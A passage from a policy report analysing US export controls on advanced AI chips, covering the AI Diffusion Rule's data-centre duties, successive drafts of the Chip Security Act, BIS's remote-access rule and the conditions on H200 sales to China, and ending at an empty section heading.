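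Some of the other terms could also have been expensive. An approved company had to show that it didn't depend on advanced AI chips from China, or on Chinese network equipment that US telecoms regulators had blacklisted. For an operator with a lot of Huawei equipment, replacing it might have cost more than the guards. This term would have benefited American chipmakers by discouraging their approved customers from buying Chinese alternatives, and it didn't require the chipmakers to add any security features.

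The guidelines also barred approved companies from training the most advanced closed AI models outside the United States and allied countries without permission. A location check could not have enforced this restriction.

### Whether any term called for a feature in the chip

The guideline on tampering came closest to requiring a security feature in the chip itself. It called for hardware as well as software, and a chip that erased its keys when someone opened it would have qualified. But the guideline made the data-centre company responsible and didn't specify where the hardware had to be, so a sealed server case or a sensor on the rack would presumably have been enough.

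Companies applying for national VEU status also had to describe on the application form how they could verify that their chips had not left the approved country. The form gave an example: "from the ping times to nearby secure servers". This describes ping-based location verification, and its inclusion in a federal regulation shows that BIS had the method in mind in January 2025.

Still, the form only asked applicants to describe their ability to check. It set no minimum accuracy and didn't require the chip to sign its reply. An applicant could have timed messages to its servers without changing the chips inside them, or proposed regular counts by staff instead of using the example.

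Even so, the duties on data-centre companies might have led them to ask chipmakers for better tools. By the end of 2025, a national VEU could have held about 100,000 H100s in one country. With eight chips per server, it would have had to account for 12,500 servers every six months, including any that had failed or changed hands. Attestation would have been quicker than reading labels, but only the chipmaker can supply the key and firmware it needs. A company that could also prove its chips' location would have had a stronger application.

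This demand would probably have been modest, because the question about location applied only to national VEUs. The companies most likely to become universal VEUs were the big American cloud companies, which buy enormous numbers of chips and already track their own equipment. They had to show that they were within the 25 and 7 per cent limits, but they could have done that with ordinary inventory records.

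The rule also gave operators no extra chips for better proof of where their chips were. A national VEU that checked every chip hourly would have had the same limit as one whose staff checked them in person twice a year. A location feature was therefore worth little more to an operator than the labour it saved.

The general approach of attaching duties to data centres still has support. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) report that a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discussed requiring approved locations, screened users and audits for advanced chips. Its members generally thought this was "quite doable" for data centres overseas, because the government can attach these conditions to the export.

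### The objections and the defence

Oracle, a large American cloud company, was one of the rule's fiercest critics. It had a direct interest, as one of the companies that would have needed universal VEU status. Its *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), published before the final text came out, called the plan "highly complex and wildly overbroad" and predicted that the rule would be one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry.

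A month later, Oracle's *America Last* (2025) attacked the list of allies. A leaked draft had included Switzerland and Poland but the final list did not, and Oracle could see no reason for the change. Israel was in the same group as Yemen. The list also excluded large markets such as India, Brazil and Mexico, as well as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The complaint about the list is persuasive when applied to the default caps, which were the same for every country in the middle group, regardless of its size or relations with Washington. Fifty thousand H100s might be more than Yemen would want, but a single large data centre could use them up. The rule allowed some differences through government assurances and national VEU status, but both depended on negotiations with the United States that an ally might reasonably resent.

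The Biden administration argued that the rule would spread American technology safely. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned against offshoring this technology and said the world's AI should run "on American rails". It also said the rule would streamline licensing for both large and small orders. In the rule's preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces, BIS argued that advanced AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks, but that the same models could bring large benefits if vetted companies used them under secure conditions.

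The claim about streamlining was true for some buyers. A university in the United Arab Emirates that had needed a licence for a few hundred chips could have bought them under the small-order exception. But the rule would have imposed a cap on some buyers that had needed no licence, such as a Polish cloud company, while offering them a way round it.

The security terms themselves are easier to defend. Diversion is easier when nobody has to account for the chips after delivery, and the rule would have required regular counts from the companies with the most chips. A front company that sent its servers on to China would have had to file false reports twice a year and pass an audit, which is harder than deceiving a supplier once. But smugglers would probably not have applied for VEU status. They could have split their purchases among shell companies, each buying up to 1,700 H100s a year under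 the small-order exception, which required a signed certificate but no inspection.

### The decision not to enforce

Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind and replace it. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. One reason BIS gave was that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS also issued three advisories on 13 May, which put more responsibility on companies to look for hidden Chinese ownership and to check buyers' claims about themselves.

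The guidelines on baseline security, cybersecurity and personnel had a later deadline of 15 January 2026, so no data centre ever had to meet them. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the federal code still contained them in August 2026, and BIS formally removed most of the rule only that November.

This left companies with a regulation that was still law but that the regulator had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury describes them as making "risk-based decisions" about compliance. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to determine whether the May press release was a rule. If it was, the Commerce Department should have submitted it to Congress.

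The promise never covered sales to China or to companies with a Chinese parent, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explains.

The 2024 data-centre programme came from a separate rule, so the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule did not end the programme. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that the earlier regulations were still in place. The programme's status since November 2026 is less certain, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the same section of the regulations, and removing that rule could have restored the 2024 wording or left something different.

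BIS names each approved company in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748 of its regulations, so readers can check there who has used the programme. The forecast of ten applications doesn't show how many BIS received or approved. BIS can also withdraw VEU status, as it did at the end of 2025 for three Chinese facilities in the older, general part of the programme.

### What a chipmaker could have lost

Suppose a chipmaker read the rule in January 2025 and spent $20 million on location software for national VEUs, expecting customers to pay an extra $200 per chip for 200,000 chips, or $40 million in all. After the May announcement, those customers would no longer need to prove anything to BIS, and the chipmaker would lose most of that expected revenue.

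The chipmaker would still have the software, which it could keep ready for a future law or offer to cloud companies that want to track their own equipment. The end of the caps would also have let it sell more chips in about 120 countries. But a rival that had spent nothing on location software would have gained just as much from that change and been $20 million better off.

A physical feature, such as a tamper sensor built into the chip's package, would have been a riskier investment because it adds to the cost of every unit and is hard to remove once production has begun. The losses were probably small, because only four months passed between the rule's release and the announcement, which is enough time to start a software project but not to redesign a chip.

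During the long wait for a replacement, a chipmaker deciding whether to continue with its location software could not tell whether data centres would ever have to meet the Diffusion Rule's security terms. The government's published agenda listed only "portions" of the rule for rescission, without making clear whether those terms were among them. In February 2026, Chemical Facility Security News reported that BIS had sent a successor rule to the White House for review (*BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026).

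## What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would bar exporters from sending covered chips abroad without a way to check whether they had been diverted. The original bills, from May 2025, would have required location verification within 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a different version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. This version allows a year and gives the Commerce Department a choice of methods, including periodic on-site audits, so Commerce could carry out the law without requiring new chip features. By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the annual defence act, but they had not published the final text.

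### How the text changed

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate as S.1705 on 8 May 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House as H.R. 3447, with four Democrats and three other Republicans. The two bills had the same main terms.

House drafters then rewrote the bill several times. In July 2025 they produced a draft substitute that would have replaced the whole text of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In August Huizenga put much the same terms into an amendment, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), to the defence bill for fiscal 2026. The amendment was plainly a working draft, since it gave Commerce two years to carry out an assessment but only one year to report the results, and it contained a drafter's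 bracketed question about what records the law would require. The proposal did not become law that year.

The committee approved its own substitute in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The main terms compare as follows:

| | May 2025 bills | July and August 2025 drafts | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
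|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Covered chips and any successors | The same, but Commerce could limit the list to chips marketed for AI data centres | Advanced AI chips | Covered chips designed or marketed for data centres |
| First deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days |
| What exporters must be able to check | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | The same, as far as Commerce's report recommends |
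| Accepted mechanisms | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure that verifies location | Audits, company certifications, pings or other methods | Audits, company certifications, pings or other methods | Audits, company certifications, pings or other methods |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The same | Commerce must require a report when a check fails to rule out diversion | Commerce may require such a report |
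| Further mechanisms | Assessment within one year, then a requirement within two more if Commerce finds any appropriate | Assessment within two years, then a requirement within two more | Assessment within two years, after which Commerce may add requirements | The same as in March |

All versions start from the 3A090 and 4A090 classifications. They also cover certain ".z" entries, which are for products classified under another heading on the control list but powerful enough to meet the AI chip test. The June 2026 amendment excludes ordinary processors and network switches.

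The bill would apply to exports to any foreign country, including sales that need no licence today, such as H100s for a Japanese company's own use in Japan. It would therefore cover more exports than any condition BIS could attach to individual licences.

### From a chip feature to a choice of methods

The May 2025 bills would have required each chip to be "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms before export. The bills defined mechanisms broadly enough to include physical security, but "outfitted" suggests something in or attached to the product. The July draft listed periodic audits as an acceptable mechanism and changed the phrase to "secured by", which, unlike "outfitted with", can arguably describe an audit.

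Suppose a Singaporean cloud company buys 10,000 H100s. Under the March 2026 text, Commerce could require an auditor to visit the company's data centre once a year, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the sales records. Nvidia would not have to write firmware or set up landmark servers. It might have to help arrange the audit, but its work would be the same whether or not the chips could prove their location.

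Company certifications would also require no change to the chip. The bill calls them "attestations", but they are statements by a company, not signed reports produced by a chip. In the 2025 drafts, only companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries could certify that all their chips were accounted for. The June 2026 amendment would also let Commerce accept certifications from other organisations it considers reliable. American companies that used certification would have to show that they kept continuous control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.

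Large American cloud companies would probably choose certification, since they already track their equipment and control their own sites. The most likely users of a chip-based feature are therefore foreign buyers, especially neoclouds (specialised companies that rent out AI chips) in countries with a high risk of diversion. The June 2026 amendment would let Commerce vary the requirements by region and company. For example, Commerce could require pings in Malaysia but accept certifications from an American company's data centre in Ireland.

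The March 2026 committee text also sets a narrower requirement than the original bills. They would have required verification of a chip's location, whereas the committee text requires a check on whether the chip has illegally reached a destination of concern. The June 2026 amendment defines these destinations as countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce names. Ping-based verification suits this narrower check. The mechanism would not have to detect an unauthorised move from Singapore to Johor, for example, though the move might still break the terms of a licence.

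Since July 2025 the House versions have also limited what the act could require of a chip's design. They do not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or any other mechanism that might hinder the chip. The July and August drafts also ruled out a mandate for "hardware-based" location verification. The June 2026 amendment narrows that exclusion to verification that needs physical changes to hardware, so firmware that uses a key already in the chip would be allowed. For an older chip such as the A100, which lacks the necessary root of trust, Commerce would have to rely on audits or certifications.

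These clauses limit what the act directs Commerce to do, and the June 2026 amendment leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. Under these clauses, though, a chipmaker does not need to redesign its hardware to comply with the act.

### What "feasible" leaves to Commerce

Laiba Rehman, a blogger who follows AI policy, quotes the main clauses of the committee text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). They require mechanisms to allow reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Commerce would have to decide what these words mean for each type of chip and buyer.

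Feasibility is already in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Feasibility could also differ between products. Nvidia already has location-checking software for chips newer than Hopper, so Commerce could easily find pings feasible for Blackwell. For the H100, Commerce would have to decide whether a method counts as feasible if the hardware supports it but the chipmaker hasn't released the firmware.

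If a technique has to be feasible on the day the act becomes law, a chipmaker could argue that Commerce can't require one that became ready six months later. That would give chipmakers a reason to delay, because finishing a feature would make it easier for Commerce to require pings rather than audits. The effect may be small for Nvidia, which already has the software, but could be larger for a rival that hasn't started.

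"Appropriate" would let Commerce consider more than whether a method works, such as its cost or a foreign government's objections. "Practicable" allows for gaps, such as chips that are switched off. But "maximum" supports stricter verification. If Nvidia's chips can answer pings every day at little cost, Commerce would find it harder to argue that a yearly audit is the most that is practicable.

It isn't clear who could hold Commerce to that reading. A section of the 2018 export control law exempts most export control decisions from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court, and the June 2026 amendment would apply that section to the act. Pressure on Commerce would therefore have to come mainly from Congress.

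The June 2026 amendment would give Commerce even more discretion. It replaces "to the maximum extent practicable" with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce would send to Congress after 210 days. The recommended mechanisms would have to detect diversion effectively, but also be technically feasible, cost-effective and compatible with American technology leadership. If Commerce recommended only audits, the binding requirement a few months later could be limited to audits.

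The amendment also includes a waiver that would let Commerce suspend the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its existing powers could not deal with the volume of competing foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. A chipmaker investing in a location feature would have to consider that strong sales by a Chinese rival such as Huawei might lead to a waiver.

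### Reporting diversion and tampering

The committee text weakened the provision on the choice of mechanism but strengthened the duty to report in one respect. Under the May 2025 bills, a licence holder would have to tell BIS promptly, but only if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

The March 2026 committee text would instead require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, after reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. If a chip in Singapore stopped answering pings, an exporter under the 2025 bills could say that a power cut might be the cause. The committee text would address this weakness, one of the main ones of pings, by treating the silence itself as a failure to confirm the chip's status, which someone would eventually have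 to report.

The benefit depends on the verification mechanism, however. Daily location checks could trigger a report within days or weeks of a chip's disappearance. If Commerce accepted yearly audits instead, a smuggler could remove a chip the day after an audit, and there would be no failed check to report for almost a year.

The March 2026 version also treats less as diversion. It omits a case the May 2025 bills covered, in which a chip stays in its approved country but goes to an unapproved user. The June 2026 amendment would make the whole reporting duty optional by telling Commerce to issue a final rule that "may include" the duty instead of one that "includes" it.

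Every version of the Act mentions tampering, including attempts to disable or fool a mechanism, but none initially requires a seal or sensor that would reveal it. A company has to report tampering only if it has evidence of it. Firmware attestation might supply some of that evidence, but an owner relying on yearly audits could easily miss a chip that someone had opened and resealed.

All the full texts would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Rehman argues this record should be compulsory. It was already optional in the May 2025 bills, so later drafters didn't weaken it. Pings in particular would depend on such a record.

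### Further mechanisms and easier exports

The bill's first requirement was always meant to be a minimum. The May 2025 bills would have required Commerce to work with the Defense Department to study further mechanisms, including ways to resist tampering, "workload verification" (checking what kind of computation a chip is running) and ways to alter the operation of illegally acquired chips. By August 2025 the drafters had removed the last two from the list, although Commerce could still study other methods it thought appropriate.

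They had also moved the assessment from one year after enactment to two. If the president signed the act in late December 2026, the dates under two of the versions would be:

| Step | May 2025 terms | March 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms required | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| Assessment of further mechanisms | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| Latest date for requiring further mechanisms | December 2029 | December 2030 |

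The last date in the March 2026 column may never apply, because under that version Commerce "may" require further mechanisms, whereas the original used "shall". A chipmaker that designs a tamper sensor into a chip would be preparing for a rule that might come four years later or not at all.

The 2025 drafts told Commerce to develop incentives for companies to adopt improved mechanisms, including faster licensing for chips that had them. A chipmaker that exceeded the minimum might therefore have sold more chips, or sold them sooner. The June 2026 amendment still calls for "incentives" but no longer mentions faster licensing.

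The bill's sponsors have also suggested that verification could lead to looser export controls in general. The opening of the Senate bill describes security mechanisms as "opening the door" to streamlined and larger shipments to more of America's partners, but this passage has no legal force. The operative clauses only require Commerce to report any recommendations for more flexible controls, and Commerce could recommend none.

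The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, assessed the committee text in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). It expects that the immediate effect would be for BIS to deny more export licences, though very few additional people and organisations would face penalties as a result. CBO also estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff to write rules, process applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate has no separate sum for BIS to inspect data centres or run landmark servers, and CBO says exporters would have to put the mechanisms in place.

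CBO does not count the security conditions as a new mandate on business. It reasons that exporters of advanced chips already need licences and have no right to receive one, so adding a condition takes nothing away from them. That reasoning is hard to apply to a sale that needs no licence now, such as the H100s for Japan. CBO does count the bill's requirement that supply-chain companies without licences provide information as a mandate, but expects it to cost less than the annual threshold of $214 million.

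### The sponsors' case and the complaints

The sponsors argue that the United States cannot safely sell its best chips abroad without knowing where they go. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said on the day of the vote that exporters need confidence that chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said the bill would make American chips harder to steal and implement the location verification recommended in the administration's AI Action Plan. Both statements appear in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

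In the same release, Huizenga described the bill more cautiously, saying it would scale up "best security practices" and encourage innovative technologies. He added that it had benefited from industry feedback and technical help from the administration. His description fits the committee text better than Moolenaar's, because Commerce could choose audits and leave chip-based location verification for later. The *Action Alert* (2026) from FDD Action, a group that lobbies for a hawkish foreign policy, urged members to support the bill, saying it would make chip manufacturers adopt technical security measures, but under the committee text that would happen only if Commerce asked for them.

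The scale of smuggling described earlier gives the sponsors a strong case for some form of check. Their case for this particular text is weaker, because the text could lead to anything from daily signed pings to an annual in-person inspection.

Rehman supports the bill's purpose but objects that it would take effect too slowly and that the audits could be too easy to cheat. Rehman has no legal training and says the post is not deeply researched, but both objections rest on the bill's wording. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced. With enough warning, a company could temporarily move diverted chips back or hide evidence of the diversion. The alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case suggests that smugglers will go to some trouble to prepare for inspectors.

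The word doesn't rule out surprise visits either, and Commerce could require them in its regulations. It might have to, since the main clause requires "reliable verification" and an audit announced a month ahead is not very reliable. But the text leaves the decision to Commerce, and a company would probably lobby for notice on the reasonable grounds that surprise visits disrupt its customers. Adding "without prior notice" for at least some audits would remove the doubt.

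Rehman acknowledges that Commerce could act before the deadlines, but agencies often use all the time they have. Officials would also need some time to consult companies, especially on how to handle foreign privacy laws, which they are asked to consider under the June 2026 amendment.

Moving from 180 days to one year would give companies about six more months to export chips without any mechanism. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled over 2024 and 2025, or about 116,000 every six months. The mechanisms would not have caught all of those, and smuggling may have slowed since then, but the delay would matter even if they caught only a fraction. Chips exported before the requirement took effect would not be covered unless someone later reexported them or transferred them within a country.

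### The route through the defence bill

The bill steadily gained support in both parties. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* lists ten co-sponsors for the Senate version by the end of February 2026, six Republicans and four Democrats, ranging from Josh Hawley to Elizabeth Warren. But the Senate did not vote on it as a separate bill. Its supporters turned instead to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

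Huizenga offered his amendment to the House's defence bill in late June 2026. In mid-July the Chip Security Act was also included in the Senate's "manager's amendment", a package of changes that senior senators agree on before debate, according to a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026). The package also contained two related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict their sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

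Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill in July because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and negotiations over a joint text continued into the autumn.

Support for the chip measures grew in November. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that spying allegations involving Nvidia made new restrictions more likely. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described growing anti-Nvidia feeling in both parties.

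The last approval needed to attach all three bills to the defence package was from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate had sent Cotton's bill to his committee. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), citing Politico, reports that he signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Bloomberg reported that they could release the package within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it.

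Which text the negotiators use could matter as much as whether they include the bill. Under the March 2026 text, Commerce would have to create a reporting rule and aim for the best practicable verification. Under Huizenga's June amendment, Commerce could omit the reporting rule, and the department's own recommendations would limit what it had to require. The draft still offered a choice of verification mechanisms in mid-November, when Newsroom America described it as allowing inspections, company attestations or pings.

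### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, plans a stricter one that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, in addition to any licence needed to export it. Unlike with an export approval, the government could keep reviewing an operating licence for as long as someone used the chip, and could refuse to renew it if the owner could not show where the chip was.

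What chipmakers would have to do depends on whether the chip itself checks the licence. If data centres only had to hold the right documents, the chip could stay as it is, but a smuggler would ignore the rule. If the chip had to confirm a valid licence before running, the chipmaker would have to build that check into the firmware or hardware and protect it against tampering. A diverted chip might then become useless to its buyer, which no version of the Chip Security Act would achieve. But a fault or a stolen signing key could also shut down a legitimate data centre, and the House drafters have kept kill switches out of the act's requirements since July 2025.

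## What do export rules and licences in force demand today?

As of December 2026, the published US terms for exporting covered chips mostly require paperwork, such as licence applications, ownership checks, customer lists and sales reports. The policy on selling Nvidia's H200 to China also requires a laboratory test, but not location verification, attestation or tamper evidence. The official summary of BIS's November 2026 remote-access rule doesn't mention any of those three features. The White House recommended in July 2025 that the government explore location verification, but BIS has not announced a requirement for it.

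### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy H100s could rent them from a data centre abroad. BIS held in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data centre could therefore give remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have needed a licence.

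The remote-access rule removes much of that freedom. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. (An executive order made "Super Intelligence" the government's new official term for AI.) Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule came out days after Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive following reports about his ties to a Megaspeed executive.

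A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer covered chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary counts. The rule's text applies to data centres anywhere that serve companies from embargoed countries, although Johnson describes it as restricting sales to data centres in those countries.

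At about 15,800 TPP per H100, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is 95 servers with eight chips each, a small part of a large data centre. With the newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, around 330 chips would reach the threshold.

If a Malaysian neocloud owned 4,000 H100s and rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the customer would have access to 15.8 million TPP. A supplier that knew about the arrangement would need a licence to ship chips for it. If the customer rented only 700, the total would be about 11.1 million TPP and this part of the rule would not apply.

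Splitting the 1,000 chips between two buildings would not necessarily help. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their work as if they were a single data centre. The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

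In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by declining to ask questions. BIS also expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, including through intermediaries.

The duty to get a licence continues after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts supplying more than the threshold to Chinese companies, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence, even if that party took no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the machine's value.

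There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see on shopping sites and social networks. A location check cannot show what chips are computing, so a data centre would have to use contracts or technical records to show that it qualified.

Data centres that were already supplying this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The 90 days cover only existing services, not chip sales. Some shipments already on their way get a separate 30-day allowance. BIS will review applications under this part of the rule case by case.

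Some operators may hesitate to apply because, to continue serving Chinese companies remotely, they may have to describe an arrangement that BIS could treat as a past violation. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that provided this service.

### Five more countries that need licences

The rule's other main licence requirement covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the risk of diversion is higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system, or bans on exports to particular companies.

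The requirement excludes American-owned buyers if the seller files reports, so an American cloud company can keep adding chips to a data centre in Johor without waiting for approval, while a Malaysian competitor there cannot. BIS describes the exclusion as applying only to the five-country requirement, so the American company would apparently still need a licence if it planned to use the chips to supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

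Under the exclusion, the licence requirement still applies to local and other foreign buyers, whose chips BIS usually finds harder to track. Megaspeed, as a Singaporean company, would now need a licence for new chips shipped to Singapore. So would the front company in the Super Micro case if it was based in one of the four Southeast Asian countries. A licensing officer could have asked where that company planned to keep $2.5 billion of servers, but would have depended largely on its answers. BIS also approves exports before delivery, so its approval doesn't show where the chips go afterwards.

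BIS could fill that gap without waiting for Congress, because it can attach conditions to sales that need a licence. The rule now requires licences for many more sales in the region where most known smuggling routes run. For example, a licence for a Malaysian neocloud could require every chip to respond to a landmark server once a week, with an inspection if too many stopped responding. Nvidia would then have a direct reason to offer location verification on the chips its Malaysian customers want.

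The rule also gives chip designers in countries where covered chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip from a foundry is a covered data-centre chip. This gives BIS more oversight of what foundries make for them, but the evidence used to overcome the presumption concerns the designer and the chip's specifications, not whether anyone could trace the chip after export.

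### What the remote-access rule says about verification

Neither BIS's summary of the remote-access rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes mentions location verification, attestation or tamper evidence. Both could have left out a minor provision of the 132-page rule, but they would be very unlikely to omit a requirement to add a security feature to every exported chip, which would be one of the rule's largest changes.

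Neither account describes faster review, an exemption or any other benefit for chips that can prove their location. The two exemptions they do describe depend on the buyer's nationality and the chips' use. An American company would therefore be exempt without any location checks, while a Malaysian company would need a licence even if its checks were perfect.

BIS could still add a credit. The rule is "interim final", meaning it took effect before the public could comment. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise the rule afterwards. Morrison Foerster points to the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres as issues for companies to raise. A chipmaker with working location software could also ask for faster licences for chips that support it.

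The November rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and a control on AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It keeps only a licence exception for advanced chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It also amends the part of the regulations that covers VEU applications, so it has probably removed the Diffusion Rule's example about ping times, an earlier reference to location checks.

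### The conditions on H200 sales to China

The January 2026 policy on the H200 sets much more detailed conditions, but they mainly concern how powerful the chips are, how many go to China and who uses them. To get case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must have been on sale in the United States when the policy came out. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the B200 is too powerful.

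Chips for Chinese customers must be exported from the United States, because reexports from other countries still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so H200s would have to be shipped to the United States first. A laboratory there then chooses which chips from each shipment to test. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the deal, and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time.

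This test checks that the exporter has described the chip's performance accurately. The laboratory measures the chip's TPP, its memory capacity and the speed of its connections to memory and other chips. It doesn't check whether the chip can sign a message or detect tampering, so a chip with no security features could pass.

The volume limit, which also has little to do with diversion, caps the total computing power shipped to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received since sales of the chip began. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s by the date of an application, China and Macau could receive up to 300,000 in all. The exporter must also show that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips that American customers need.

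The conditions on users are stricter. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, and that military users and blacklisted organisations will not get remote access. The exporter must also list intended cloud customers from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

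The exporter has to describe physical security at the buyer's site. The policy calls for "sufficient security procedures" there but doesn't define them, whereas the Diffusion Rule was far more specific. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the exporter's certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". BIS could therefore ask for a signed location report, but the policy doesn't require the chip to be able to produce one.

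Location verification would be less useful here than in Malaysia, because the chips are supposed to be in China. A ping could show that an H200 was still in the Shanghai area, but not whether it had moved from an approved company to a military laboratory across the city. Attestation could help more by confirming during an inspection that the machines contained the chips BIS had licensed.

The policy also treats the same Chinese company differently depending on where it wants the chips. An application to send H200s to the company's data centre in Shanghai can get case-by-case review, but an application to send them to its data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. BIS might therefore want to know whether a Chinese company had moved approved chips abroad, and ping-based verification could detect that.

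BIS expects the policy to bring 100 more licence applications a year, which would take 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes each. This estimate covers filling in forms. Testing the chips and screening the buyer's customers would take much longer, and the exporter, the laboratory and the buyer would do most of that work. A chipmaker that exports its own chips would do some of it, but could meet every published condition without changing the chip.

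Individual licences may contain further terms, which BIS doesn't normally publish. The January policy therefore shows what an exporter must do to get case-by-case review, but not everything BIS may have demanded before approving a particular sale.

### Approvals for the Gulf

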